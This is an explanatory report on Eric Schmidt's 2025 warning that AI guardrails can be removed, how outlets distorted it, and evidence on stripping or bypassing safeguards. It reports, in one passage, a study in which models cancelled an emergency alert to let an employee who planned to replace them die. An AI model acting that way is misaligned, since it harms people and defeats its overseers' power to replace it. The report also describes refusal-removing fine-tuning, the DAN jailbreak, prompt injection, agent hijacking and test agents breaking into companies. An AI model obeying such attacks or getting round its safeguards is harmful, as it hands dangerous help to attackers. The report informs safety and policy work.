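# Eric Schmidt's 2025 warning that AI models can lose their guardrails and "learn how to kill someone"

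## What did Eric Schmidt say at the Sifted Summit?

On 8 October 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told a technology conference in London that people can remove the protections that keep artificial intelligence (AI) models from giving dangerous answers. A model is a trained AI system that produces answers, such as the one behind a chatbot. Schmidt gave "how to kill someone" as an example of what models learn in training, and news outlets soon repeated the phrase. Some distorted his meaning. In the subheading of *Ex-Google CEO Says AI Models Can ‘Learn How to Kill’*, for example, the Daily Beast wrote that AI "can be taught homicidal tendencies". Schmidt had said that models pick up such knowledge in ordinary training and that hackers can remove the safeguards that stop them from revealing it.

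Schmidt spoke at the Sifted Summit, a conference run by Sifted, a news outlet that covers European startups. He gave an informal on-stage interview to John Thornhill, Sifted's founder and editorial director. Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and later worked on national security. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, he chaired the US National Security Commission on AI and in 2021 founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works to keep the United States competitive as AI and other new technologies change security and the economy. He wrote *The Age of AI* with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. A second book with Kissinger, *Genesis*, appeared about a year after Kissinger's death in 2023, according to Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts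 Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025).

Schmidt's warning about hacked models was one answer in a largely bullish conversation, and Sifted's own coverage was mostly about money and Europe. *Ex-Google CEO tells UK founders* (Coulter, 2025) reported that he urged British founders not to sell their companies early: "Please don't sell for $100m. Please wait for $10bn." He blamed underinvestment and complex regulation for Europe's weak position in AI. He also called AI "underhyped, not overhyped", a line that *AI’s double bubble trouble* (Thornhill, 2025) quoted in the Financial Times the following week. He was cheerful about the investment boom: "Bubbles are great. May the bubbles continue." He argued that bubbles push capital into new technology and infrastructure that the world goes on to use.

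### The record of his words

Sifted published an edited podcast version, *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt*, on 14 October 2025, which Lewin (2025) introduced. The episode page has the audio and a short description but no transcript. The description covers the boom, Ukraine's lessons for automation in defence and Europe's chances in AI, but doesn't mention hacking or proliferation.

Published accounts of the passage rely largely on CNBC, the American business news channel. NDTV's *'There's Evidence': Ex-Google CEO Warns AI Models Can 'Learn To Kill Someone'* credits CNBC for the quotations, and The Daily Beast refers readers to it. *Former Google CEO Warns About AI Hacking Vulnerabilities* (Mousicos, 2025) has the central sentences in the same words. The three articles probably share a source, so their agreement should not count as three separate confirmations. Fox News' *Former Google CEO warns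 AI systems can be hacked* prints several sentences that the other three lack, including the only direct quotation about a non-proliferation regime.

### The passage, sentence by sentence

According to Mousicos, Schmidt was asked whether AI is more destructive than nuclear weapons. According to NDTV, he was asked whether it could become more dangerous than they are. Schmidt spoke of "the bad stuff that AI can do" and then said, "Is there a possibility of a proliferation problem in AI? Absolutely."

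Schmidt said yes, but to a different question. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous technology to more holders, while destructiveness is how much harm one use of it can do. Someone could believe that AI spreads far more easily than the bomb and still consider the bomb much more destructive. In the quoted remarks, Schmidt doesn't say which is more destructive.

Schmidt then said there is evidence that "you can take models, closed or open", and "hack them to remove their guardrails". Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text through it and adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, step by step until it predicts text well. The weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it. Developers of open models publish the weights for anyone to download, while developers of closed models keep them and let others use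 the model only through the developer's service. Guardrails are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help: training it to refuse certain requests, filtering what goes in and what comes out, and monitoring customers' accounts.

"Hack" covers very different acts for open and closed models. A person who has downloaded an open model can change its weights, for example by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples, in this case examples of compliance. The developer's account monitoring does not come with the download. An outsider can usually only type text to a closed model, so the usual tool is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse. Fox News recalls a 2023 jailbreak called DAN ("Do Anything Now"), in which people threatened ChatGPT with digital death if it refused a request. DAN's users changed only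 their own messages, although Fox News calls it a modified version of ChatGPT. The Daily Beast also mentions prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator.

Schmidt then said of AI models, "So in the course of their training, they learn a lot of things ..."

The phrase "in the course of their training" shows that hacking doesn't cause the learning, since developers train a model before they release it. A hurried reader could think otherwise because hacking comes first and learning second, with a "So" between them (Fox News drops the "So"; NDTV and Mousicos keep it). The training text includes toxicology, crime reporting, military history and murder mysteries, so a model can learn about killing without anyone teaching it on purpose. "Learn" also means less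 here than it would for a person. The model's weights come to hold information about how people die and how others have killed them, which doesn't imply a wish to kill anyone.

Schmidt praised the major companies, which he said "make it impossible for those models to answer that question". He called this a "good decision" and, according to Fox News, added, "They do it well, and they do it for the right reasons." But he then qualified this, saying "there's evidence that they can be reverse-engineered". According to NDTV, he added that there are "many other examples of that nature".

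Taken literally, the two halves contradict each other, because protections that made an answer impossible could not be defeated. "Impossible" most likely describes the product as an ordinary customer uses it. Someone who asks the question plainly gets a refusal, but someone who works at it can get an answer. On that reading, "impossible" was too strong and "they do it well" was generous. "Reverse-engineered" is also loose, since it normally means taking a finished product apart to find out how it works, and an attacker need not do that to get past a refusal. It is unclear whether "they" refers to the models or to the protections, but the meaning is much the same either way.

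Schmidt cited "evidence" twice, but none of these reports identifies a study, incident or model that he had in mind. The strength of his claim about "closed or open" models depends on what that evidence was. A demonstration that someone had fine-tuned an open model until it stopped refusing would support the claim about open models. A jailbreak that worked on a commercial chatbot for a week, until the company patched it, would only weakly support the claim about closed ones.

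Fox News also quotes Schmidt as saying, "We need a non-proliferation regime". Such a regime is a set of treaties, inspections and export rules that limit who can obtain a dangerous technology, and the phrase is modeled on the one for nuclear weapons. Fox News presents the quote with a comparison to the early nuclear era, when a powerful technology had few global controls. Schmidt clearly implies that AI has no adequate regime now.

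### Four claims

The passage mixes statements about how models work, what companies do, what attackers can do and what governments have failed to set up. Pulled apart, they come to this:

1. Models learn dangerous things in ordinary training, along with everything else.
2. The major companies stop their models from passing those things on.
3. People can undo that protection, in closed models as well as in open ones.
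4. No good non-proliferation regime exists for AI.

In Schmidt's warning, "learn" refers to training and "hack" refers to removing the guardrails. If hackers had to teach a model how to kill, they would need the knowledge themselves, and the model would add little to what they could already do. If the model already has the knowledge from training, an attacker only has to get past its refusal and may learn something new. Developers can also intervene earlier by trying to keep the most dangerous material out of the training text.

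Some of Schmidt's claims could also be wrong while others are right. If guardrails prove easy to remove from open models but hard to remove from closed ones, he would be half right about hacking and still right about training. The case for a non-proliferation regime also depends on whether what the guardrails block is dangerous enough to justify such controls. "How to kill someone" is a poor test of that, because anyone can find an answer in a library.

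### Earlier versions of the warning

Schmidt's own earlier examples were more specific. At the Wall Street Journal's CEO Council Summit in London in May 2023, he called his concern about AI "existential", by which he meant many people "harmed or killed". Fortune (2023) dates the talk to Wednesday the 24th, while Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence poses ‘existential risk’ and could kill many people* dates it to the Tuesday. The Examiner quotes him warning that AI systems might find zero-day exploits, which attack software through flaws its makers don't yet know about, or "discover new kinds of biology". He said that this was "fiction today" but that he expected it to come true reasonably soon, and that the task was to make sure such systems "are not misused by evil people".

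He also compared AI to nuclear weapons at the same event, which helps explain why, two years later, he answered a question about destructive power by talking about proliferation. Nuclear weapons depended on enriched uranium, which was scarce. "We are alive today because it was really hard to get that," Information Age quotes him as saying. Training a leading AI model takes large numbers of scarce chips, but the finished model is a computer file that can be copied for almost nothing.

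In November 2023, Schmidt said at the Axios AI+ Summit that the guardrails companies add to their products "aren't enough" to control capabilities that could endanger humanity within five to ten years, Axios reported. He pointed out that the world took about 18 years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki to reach a treaty on nuclear tests, and said of AI, "We don't have that kind of time," according to MeriTalk.

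Two months later, on 24 January 2024, Schmidt was the guest at an NTI forum on AI and on nuclear and biological security. He expected "the possibility of extreme risk events" within a decade. As he later did in London, he credited the industry with "working really hard" on guardrails. An account of the evening by Jaworek, who directs NTI's nuclear policy programme, contains early versions of two of the London claims. One is the danger from systems that pick up skills their developers neither taught them nor anticipated. The other is misuse of openly available models, for which Schmidt's example was the synthesis of deadly pathogens. "The dispersion of these tools is so fast," he said, that trouble would come from somewhere unexpected.

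In February 2025, Schmidt said he feared that "North Korea, or Iran, or even Russia" might misuse AI, according to the BBC's *Ex-Google boss fears for AI 'Bin Laden scenario'*. He also worried about a "truly evil person" using some part of modern life to harm innocent people. The harm he described was again a biological attack. A month later he published a paper with Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. The paper warned against a state-led race to superintelligence, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*. It also proposed non-proliferation for AI, so Schmidt had already used the term before he spoke in London.

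Schmidt had thus said most of this at least a year before October 2025. The phrase "closed or open" has the least precedent in his earlier remarks. At the NTI forum, his concern about stolen or misused tools was mainly about models that anyone can download. At the Axios summit, he called the companies' guardrails too weak but didn't say that outsiders could remove them. In London, he mentioned the major companies' closed models in the same sentence as open ones.

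## How was the remark reported, and who responded to it?

Sifted hosted the interview but left the warning out of its own news report. Coulter's 8 October story led with Schmidt's plea to founders and put it in the context of a run of takeovers of European AI startups, such as the American chipmaker AMD's purchase of Finland's Silo AI for $665m. Thornhill, who conducted the interview and is also innovation editor of the Financial Times, wrote a column there on 16 October about whether AI investment was a bubble. He used Schmidt's thought experiment about what a company would be worth if it built a superintelligence ("a very, very large number") but didn't mention hacked models. The omission is not a sign that he thought the warning wrong, since the column was about valuations.

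Sifted, which ran the event, misquoted Schmidt in its own coverage. Coulter first reported that he told founders to hold out for $100bn, and Sifted later corrected the figure to $10bn. *Sifted Summit 2025* (Coulter, 2025), a picture round-up published five days after the interview, still quoted him as saying "Aim for $100bn."

CNBC picked out the killing example, putting "They learn how to kill someone" in a headline on 9 October. Most later stories drew on its report. NDTV, The Daily Beast and the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, in *Former Google CEO Warns of AI’s Security Risks*, all credit CNBC, as does the Chinese-language version that 莊 compiled for the Taiwanese financial site cnyes.

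Some writers name no source, but their choice of quotations suggests a shared one. Hamid, in *Google's Eric Schmidt warns AI could be hacked*, goes from the warning to the "alien intelligence" of Schmidt's books with Kissinger, then to ChatGPT's early growth and investors' "hard-earned dollars". ForkLog and 莊 use the same passages in the same order, which would be unlikely if the journalists had worked separately from the full interview.

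Other sites then reposted Hamid's article for the cryptocurrency outlet Cryptopolitan, making one account look like several. The data site CryptoRank carries it, and so does the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, whose copy, *Google's Eric Schmidt warns AI could be hacked* (2025), is followed by a disclaimer that MEXC does not guarantee its accuracy. Someone who searches for the remark will find it on many sites, but most of them add no evidence that Schmidt said it.

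### How the meaning changed

The worst retellings reverse cause and effect, turn knowledge into intent, or turn the interviewer's question into Schmidt's answer.

Schmidt described the learning as part of ordinary training, before any hacking. Hamid's headline, that AI "could be hacked and eventually learn to kill", reverses that order. Fox News makes the same mistake twice. Its opening paragraph describes systems that people can hack and retrain "in ways that make them dangerous", and a picture caption has Schmidt warning that hacked AI "could learn dangerous behaviors". Fox's version is possible with an open model, which someone can download and train further to teach it new things. But it fits closed models badly, because a person who jailbreaks a chatbot by typing to it doesn't retrain it.

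The mistake also affects Fox's advice to readers, which includes installing antivirus software and paying for a service that removes personal data from the web. Those measures may protect a reader's computer and privacy, but they don't stop a stranger from talking a model into explaining how to poison someone, which is much closer to what worried Schmidt.

The Daily Beast kept the word "how" in its headline, but the line underneath referred to "homicidal tendencies", which implies that the models are disposed to kill. Schmidt did not say this. Other outlets changed his meaning less, by dropping the "how" from his phrase "learn how to kill someone". NDTV's headline has "Learn To Kill Someone" in quotation marks, which suggests that models learn to carry out killings rather than learn how killing is done.

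It then cited a study by the AI developer Anthropic that reinforces the same impression. Anthropic tested 16 leading models in invented scenarios. In one, an employee who intended to replace the model was trapped in a server room with lethal oxygen and temperature levels, and many of the models cancelled the alert to the emergency services. The study is about what a model might do to a person on its own initiative. It isn't evidence for Schmidt's concern, which was what a person might do with a model after getting past its guardrails, though both risks are worth worrying about.

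The nuclear comparison came from the interviewer. Hamid has Schmidt saying that AI could be more destructive than "what destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki", but the next paragraph prints the exchange, in which Schmidt is asked whether AI could be more damaging than nuclear weapons and answers about proliferation. Hamid's readers can therefore catch the error. 莊 leaves the question out, so Schmidt seems to volunteer a warning that AI might in some circumstances do more damage than nuclear arms, and readers can't tell from the article that he was responding to a question.

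Unlike the outlets that garbled the remark, Mousicos reports the nuclear question as a question and gives the sentences about training intact. *Eric Schmidt Warns AI Models Can Be Hacked to Strip Safety Guardrails*, a short summary on the news aggregator Particle.news, is more careful than several full articles about who said what. It credits the material on attack methods to "reporters" and the rest to Schmidt. However, its line about training that "exposes lethal know-how" is muddled, because training puts the know-how into a model and a successful attack exposes it.

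### Changes inside the quotation marks

At least two outlets altered a quotation. Unlike a loose paraphrase, an altered quotation gives readers no sign that they are reading the reporter's words.

ForkLog quotes Schmidt as saying, after "Absolutely", that the risks come from the technology "potentially falling into the hands of malicious actors". NDTV's quotation, taken from CNBC, ends at "Absolutely". Hamid, Mousicos and 莊 all make the point about malicious actors in their own words, outside quotation marks. Most likely, CNBC wrote the sentence to explain what Schmidt meant and ForkLog mistook it for his. ForkLog publishes in Russian as well as English, and its other quotations read like English translated into Russian and back. For example, "a possibility of a proliferation problem" has become "a likelihood of a problem with the spread of AI". The added sentence is a fair gloss on Schmidt's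 point, but it isn't reliable as a quotation.

Mahasenan (2025), in *Ex-Google CEO Schmidt Warns of AI Security Risks*, made a more consequential change for the news site Catenaa. The article replaces the killing example inside the quotation, so that the models learn a lot of things, "including dangerous capabilities". This sounds more sober but is a stronger claim, because people who work on AI safety use the phrase for serious matters such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, not for information found in any library. Mahasenan's paraphrases are also loose. According to Hamid's fuller quotation, Schmidt expected AI to exceed human abilities "over time" and called it an alien intelligence "more or less under our control". Mahasenan wrote that current systems already surpass people in some areas, and called the alien intelligence "controlled" without the qualification.

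The most important disputed quotation is "We need a non-proliferation regime", which Fox attributes to Schmidt. ForkLog, 莊, Hamid and Mahasenan all report him saying that no adequate regime exists, but none quotes him demanding one. Fox also says he warned of "rogue models" spreading unchecked without enforcement, a warning that none of the other accounts includes. Fox published on 17 October, more than a week after the summit, and its writer may have listened to the recording or turned CNBC's paraphrase into direct speech.

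The wording of the quotation remains unconfirmed. The quotation fits Schmidt's views, since he had co-written a paper that March proposing non-proliferation for AI, but a line that a writer invented or misremembered would probably fit them too. Sifted's podcast can't rule the quotation out, because Lewin calls it an "edited" version of the conversation, and it could omit something Schmidt said on stage. It is safer to report that Schmidt said there was no good non-proliferation regime for AI.

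### The DAN jailbreak

Several outlets illustrate the warning with DAN, the 2023 jailbreak of ChatGPT, and some of them wrongly credit Schmidt with the example. Hamid writes that he "described two methods of attack", prompt injection and jailbreaking, and that "for Eric" such cases prove that safety measures are weak. Mahasenan also says he cited both methods. But neither article quotes Schmidt using either term or mentioning DAN. 莊 attributes the account of the two attack types to CNBC, and this agrees with Particle.news. CNBC most likely added the explanation and the example for readers unfamiliar with jailbreaking.

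The attribution matters because Schmidt never identified his "evidence". Readers who think he meant DAN will judge his claim by a jailbreak that was more than two years old when he spoke.

A few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, users began asking it to play DAN, a character who had no rules to follow and faced "death" for refusing. This required no technical skill. According to Hamid, the chatbot explained illegal acts in this role and even praised Adolf Hitler.

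A threat could work on the early ChatGPT even though the software had no life to lose. A chatbot writes whatever best continues the text in front of it, within limits that its developer has tried to train into it. In a story where a character must answer or die, the natural next line is an answer, and the early ChatGPT sometimes gave one despite its training to refuse.

DAN supports part of what Schmidt said, because ChatGPT was a closed model and ordinary people got past its refusals. DAN is not evidence about open models.

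The DAN example is also weak evidence about the models of 2025, let alone later ones. Once a jailbreak is famous, the developer can train the next model to refuse it or block messages that resemble it. Resisting DAN doesn't make a newer model secure, though, because attackers can use other prompts. The chatbot's praise for Hitler is vile, but it doesn't help anyone hurt people. "Illegal acts" could range from picking a lock to something far worse, and Hamid doesn't say which acts the chatbot explained or whether the explanations were correct.

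Liz Ticong of the technology site eWeek made the larger claim that "the same logic applies to newer models", which she attributed to researchers without naming any. Murrell (2025) quotes the passage at length in *AI Can Leap Over Its Guardrails*. Ticong may well be right, but confirming the claim would require testing attacks on those newer models.

### Few replies

People repeated the remark more than they debated it. The dated articles were published between 8 and 20 October 2025, and none quotes an AI company, an official or a named researcher replying to Schmidt. Reporters instead quoted older statements by other people alongside his, which gave the impression that several people were giving similar warnings at the same time.

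NDTV cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks used in today's models. In August 2025 Hinton had said that AI systems might develop their own languages for thinking, so that people could no longer follow what they were planning. NDTV also cited an April paper from Google DeepMind that divides the risks of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Under that division, Hinton's remark has little to do with Schmidt's, and either could be right even if the other were wrong. Schmidt described misuse, whereas Hinton was worried about models with plans of their own, which is closer to misalignment.

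Fox News quoted Elon Musk's 2023 remark about a "non-zero chance of it going Terminator", which again is about machines turning on people. It also quoted Schmidt's own "existential" remark from May 2023, but said only that he made it at "another event". Science Times (2023) covered that remark at the time.

The writers who did push back mostly disputed his optimism about money. Schmidt had argued that investors must expect enormous returns, or they would not take the risk. Mousicos answered that some business leaders spend on AI for fear of missing out, and that studies disagree about whether the technology has had any economic effect. Mousicos agreed with him about hacking, writing that there is "plenty of evidence" that attacks on AI models work.

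Cynthia Murrell's blog post of 20 October comes closest to a considered response. She was reacting to an eWeek article that cites CNBC, so she was relying on secondary reports of what Schmidt said on stage in London. Murrell accepts that people can get around guardrails, and argues that a system that predicts the next word is easy to fool, however many layers its developers add. Her example is a filter that blocks the word "kill" but misses "unalive". Word lists do have this weakness, but developers also train models to refuse requests, and a model that has learned what "unalive" means may refuse that one too. Her example therefore doesn't show whether guardrails more sophisticated than a word list would fail.

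She ends by asking whether the benefits of AI are worth the risk. She notes that Schmidt thinks they are and that he foresees breakthroughs in science and industry, then adds, "Also to substantial profits. Ah, there it is."

### Schmidt's interests

Murrell's jibe is partly fair, because Schmidt does have a stake in AI. BGR's *Former Google Boss Warns Of AI 'Bin Laden Scenario'* describes him as "currently an investor in AI". He also has ties to defence. At a conference of the Milken Institute (2025), the announcer introduced him as executive chairman and chief executive of Relativity Space, a rocket company, and his interviewer added that he advises the Pentagon. The group he co-founded and chairs runs an AI and defence expo in Washington, which Fortune (2025) said seemed to be "really about Schmidt's vision for the future of AI". By Fortune's account, he had argued in a TED talk the month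 before, as he did in London, that people should welcome AI and that the race to dominate it could go badly wrong.

These interests could influence a warning in several ways. Calling a technology dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may benefit someone who invests in it. Strict rules on open models would help companies that sell access to closed ones. A man who advises the military may also be quick to see a new technology as a weapon. But some of what Schmidt said in London fits poorly with a commercial motive. He said that people can hack closed models too, which is unlikely to help sell them, and an effective non-proliferation regime would restrict the leading AI companies as well as their imitators.

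As an AI investor, Schmidt has an obvious reason to think well of AI companies. That is more reason for caution about his praise of the major companies' guardrails and motives, for which he offered no evidence.

None of this shows whether the warning is true. Murrell's objection helps to explain why Schmidt considers the benefits worth the risk, but whether a model's guardrails can be removed doesn't depend on who says so or what shares that person owns. Schmidt's interests matter most when listeners have only his word to go on. That was the case for the "evidence" he mentioned in London but did not identify, so his claim that it exists should carry little weight compared with published attacks on actual models.

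## Can guardrails be removed from both open and closed models?

Published tests support Schmidt's claim about guardrails for both kinds of model, although attackers can remove them only from open ones. Someone who has downloaded an open model can permanently strip out its refusals. Attacks on a closed model can at best bypass its guardrails, which stay in place for everyone else and which the developer can repair. How much harm follows depends on what information the model can provide and whether the attacker could have found it elsewhere.

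### Why the knowledge survives

Refusal training comes after a model has picked up most of its knowledge, and it uses far less text than the earlier training. The filters around the finished model are often classifiers, separate programs that block messages and answers that look harmful.

Refusal training mostly changes how a model responds to questions and leaves its knowledge largely intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that likened the effect of such late training to a thin "wrapper" around the model's underlying abilities. A little more training can remove this wrapper. Classifiers are even easier to remove, since whoever runs the model can leave them off.

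Anthropic's products show that a model's safeguards can be separate from its knowledge. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as "the same underlying model", so the company did not have to train a second model with less knowledge for the public. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing biomedical or security work can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in those fields.

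Developers also switch guardrails off themselves for tests, sometimes with bad results. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during an internal test in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its models hacked three companies during testing while running without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions.

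### Open models

A downloaded model comes without the developer's classifiers and monitoring, so the only guardrails left are the refusals it was trained to give. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* concludes that basic techniques can remove these cheaply, based on two years of government testing of more than 30 leading systems.

OpenAI showed that guardrails can be removed from its own open model, gpt-oss. Before releasing it in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers gave a copy further training that rewarded compliance. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the copy then refused almost no unsafe requests and did as well as before on a general science test. On a biology test that requires long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. A version given anti-refusal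 training and extra training in biology beat the human experts' score. Some of that gain came from new skill, but the released model's zero did not measure what it knew.

Models can also lose their guardrails by accident. Schneier (2026), in *Research on Models Engaging in Genie-Like Behavior*, drew attention to a study of open models that other researchers had trained further on harmless mathematics or programming problems. Many of the models became more willing to help with harmful requests. Asked to plan the theft of customers' credit card details, for instance, a model might reason that the user could be a security professional testing a shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested it. Including a small amount of safety material in the extra training prevented the problem. This helps companies that want to keep the guardrails when they adapt a model, but someone who wants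 to remove them will leave the safety material out.

Open models also differ in how well they resist attacks made only through prompts. On 30 September 2025, eight days before Schmidt spoke, the US government published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, carried out by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that a common jailbreak got DeepSeek's most secure model to respond to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI also planted instructions meant to divert agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow those instructions, and in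 simulations the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

The announcement is partly political (it quotes the commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates"), but a gap of 94 to 8 is too large to dismiss for that reason. The gap doesn't separate open models from closed ones, because the American models in the evaluation included gpt-oss, which is also open. An open model that resists jailbreak prompts can still lose its guardrails through retraining, which is how Wallace and colleagues got gpt-oss to stop refusing.

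Once people have copies of a model, its developer cannot recall them. The company can publish a safer version after a flaw is found, but anyone can keep the old one. Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to train away, with little success so far. O'Brien and colleagues found that earlier methods consistently failed within several hundred steps of further training, each step being one small adjustment of the weights.

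### Closed models

A closed model is harder to attack than an open one because its developer can ban accounts and add a new defence after each successful attack.

These defences have improved a great deal but are still not secure. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work across many kinds of malicious request, for every system it had tested. The answers these attacks produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

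The institute also measured how long its experts took to bypass the guardrails of two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes for the first system, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours and required a new attack, roughly a 40-fold increase in effort. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer. But a novice may not have to invent an attack, because a published one saves later users most of the work until the developer blocks it.

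Biological misuse is also among the best defended areas, so those 7 hours overstate how well models are protected in general. The institute found it much easier to get harmful help on other subjects, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models did not resist attacks much better. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness, which depended mainly on how much work a company had put into its defences.

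In July 2026, researchers at the technology company Cisco also got past the guardrails of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, obtaining information about biological weapons within five conversational turns. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported success rates of up to 88%. Five turns looks far worse than 7 hours of expert effort, but the two results may measure different things. "Information about biological weapons" can mean anything from history to usable instructions, and the UK AI Security Institute warns that getting an answer from a model does not show that the answer is correct or that a novice could use it. The Cisco result is good evidence that the guardrails can be bypassed, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous the resulting answers are.

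In the summer of 2026, Anthropic also repaired the guardrails of Claude Fable 5 after one jailbreak alarmed the US government enough to restrict the model. By 1 July the model was back with a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure covers only the known attack, not new ones. Still, every user of the service got the fix at once, which no developer of an open model can ensure.

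Strong filters also block legitimate users. Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. In August, according to Constantin, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A company can make a closed model safer by turning away more legitimate users, but commercial pressure encourages it to turn away fewer. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, that its cybersecurity classifiers would continue to block some harmless uses as a precaution. The company had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, though this is weaker than evidence that none exists.

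Schmidt's claim that guardrails can be removed from models, "closed or open", therefore holds, but the two problems are unequal. Someone who removes them from an open model has a permanently altered copy and can share it. Getting past the guardrails of a well-defended closed model takes skill and time, and the method may work only until the company notices.

### What a stripped model adds

The objection that any library has the answer is largely right when it comes to killing one person. Constantin reports that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons after an upgrade in summer 2025, and that biology experts judged some of the answers "dangerously accurate", but the same is true of a toxicology textbook. The relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much more harm a person can do with the model than with the other sources available to them. For a single killing, uplift is probably small.

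Mass harm is different because lack of factual knowledge is rarely the obstacle. Someone trying to make a biological weapon has to choose a method, adapt it to the equipment at hand and work out why an experiment failed. An experienced colleague would help more with this than books, and a model can provide some of the same help as a colleague.

The UK AI Security Institute tested this directly by asking people without a scientific background to write step-by-step laboratory instructions, called a protocol, for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people who used leading AI models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would mean about one in three succeeded with a model. The comparison with the internet makes this better evidence than a test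 score, because it accounts for the objection that the information is already available in libraries. Writing a protocol is still a long way from carrying it out, although the institute also reports internal studies in which novices with access to a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks.

Guardrails matter when a model could help someone do serious harm. Anthropic judged in September 2026 that the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 could "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

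It is less clear whether the same was true of open models when Schmidt spoke, and the best evidence is OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had expert staff and a computing budget of more than a million dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, gathered specialist biology data and trained the model to research questions on the web. They also trained a version on hacking challenges. They then compared the results with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that did not refuse requests.

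In OpenAI's internal tests, the altered gpt-oss generally scored below o3. In biology, it beat o3 by one point on one test and lost on the others, and it was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points above a DeepSeek open model that could browse the web. OpenAI rated o3 itself below "High" capability, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach High capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

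OpenAI had an interest in this result because it wanted to release the model, but its method was sound and unusually demanding. Most developers had only reported how often their open models refused requests, which is of little use for judging a model whose refusals anyone can remove. In August 2025, then, an open model with its guardrails removed added little to what people could already get from other open models.

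That conclusion is probably out of date. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology when the study appeared. The UK AI Security Institute cites outside estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months. If that lag holds for biology, open models would have reached a similar level during 2026, with guardrails that anyone can remove.

Progress in hacking has been faster still. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in unaided in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that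 its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results show what the models can do without those safeguards rather than what a customer of the public service can do. The results probably overstate that ability somewhat, since Thesis9 notes that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

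A closed model's new abilities matter even before any open model matches them, because the gap may not last. In 2025, open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, and the UK AI Security Institute found in tests earlier in 2026 that the gap had narrowed. It cautioned that this did not show whether open models would repeat the most recent leaps. The institute argues that guardrails on closed models keep the newest abilities from most attackers while open models lag, which gives defenders time to fix software or prepare for an outbreak.

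### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can keep a model from learning some dangerous information by filtering its training text. An attacker who removes the model's guardrails then can't get that information from the model.

O'Brien and colleagues, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested the idea in August 2025. They trained several models of identical design from scratch, each on the same amount of text. They left the text for one model unfiltered. For the others, they first searched the text for terms associated with biological threats. The strictest filter dropped every document containing two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main training text. A gentler version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which restored those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for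 training.

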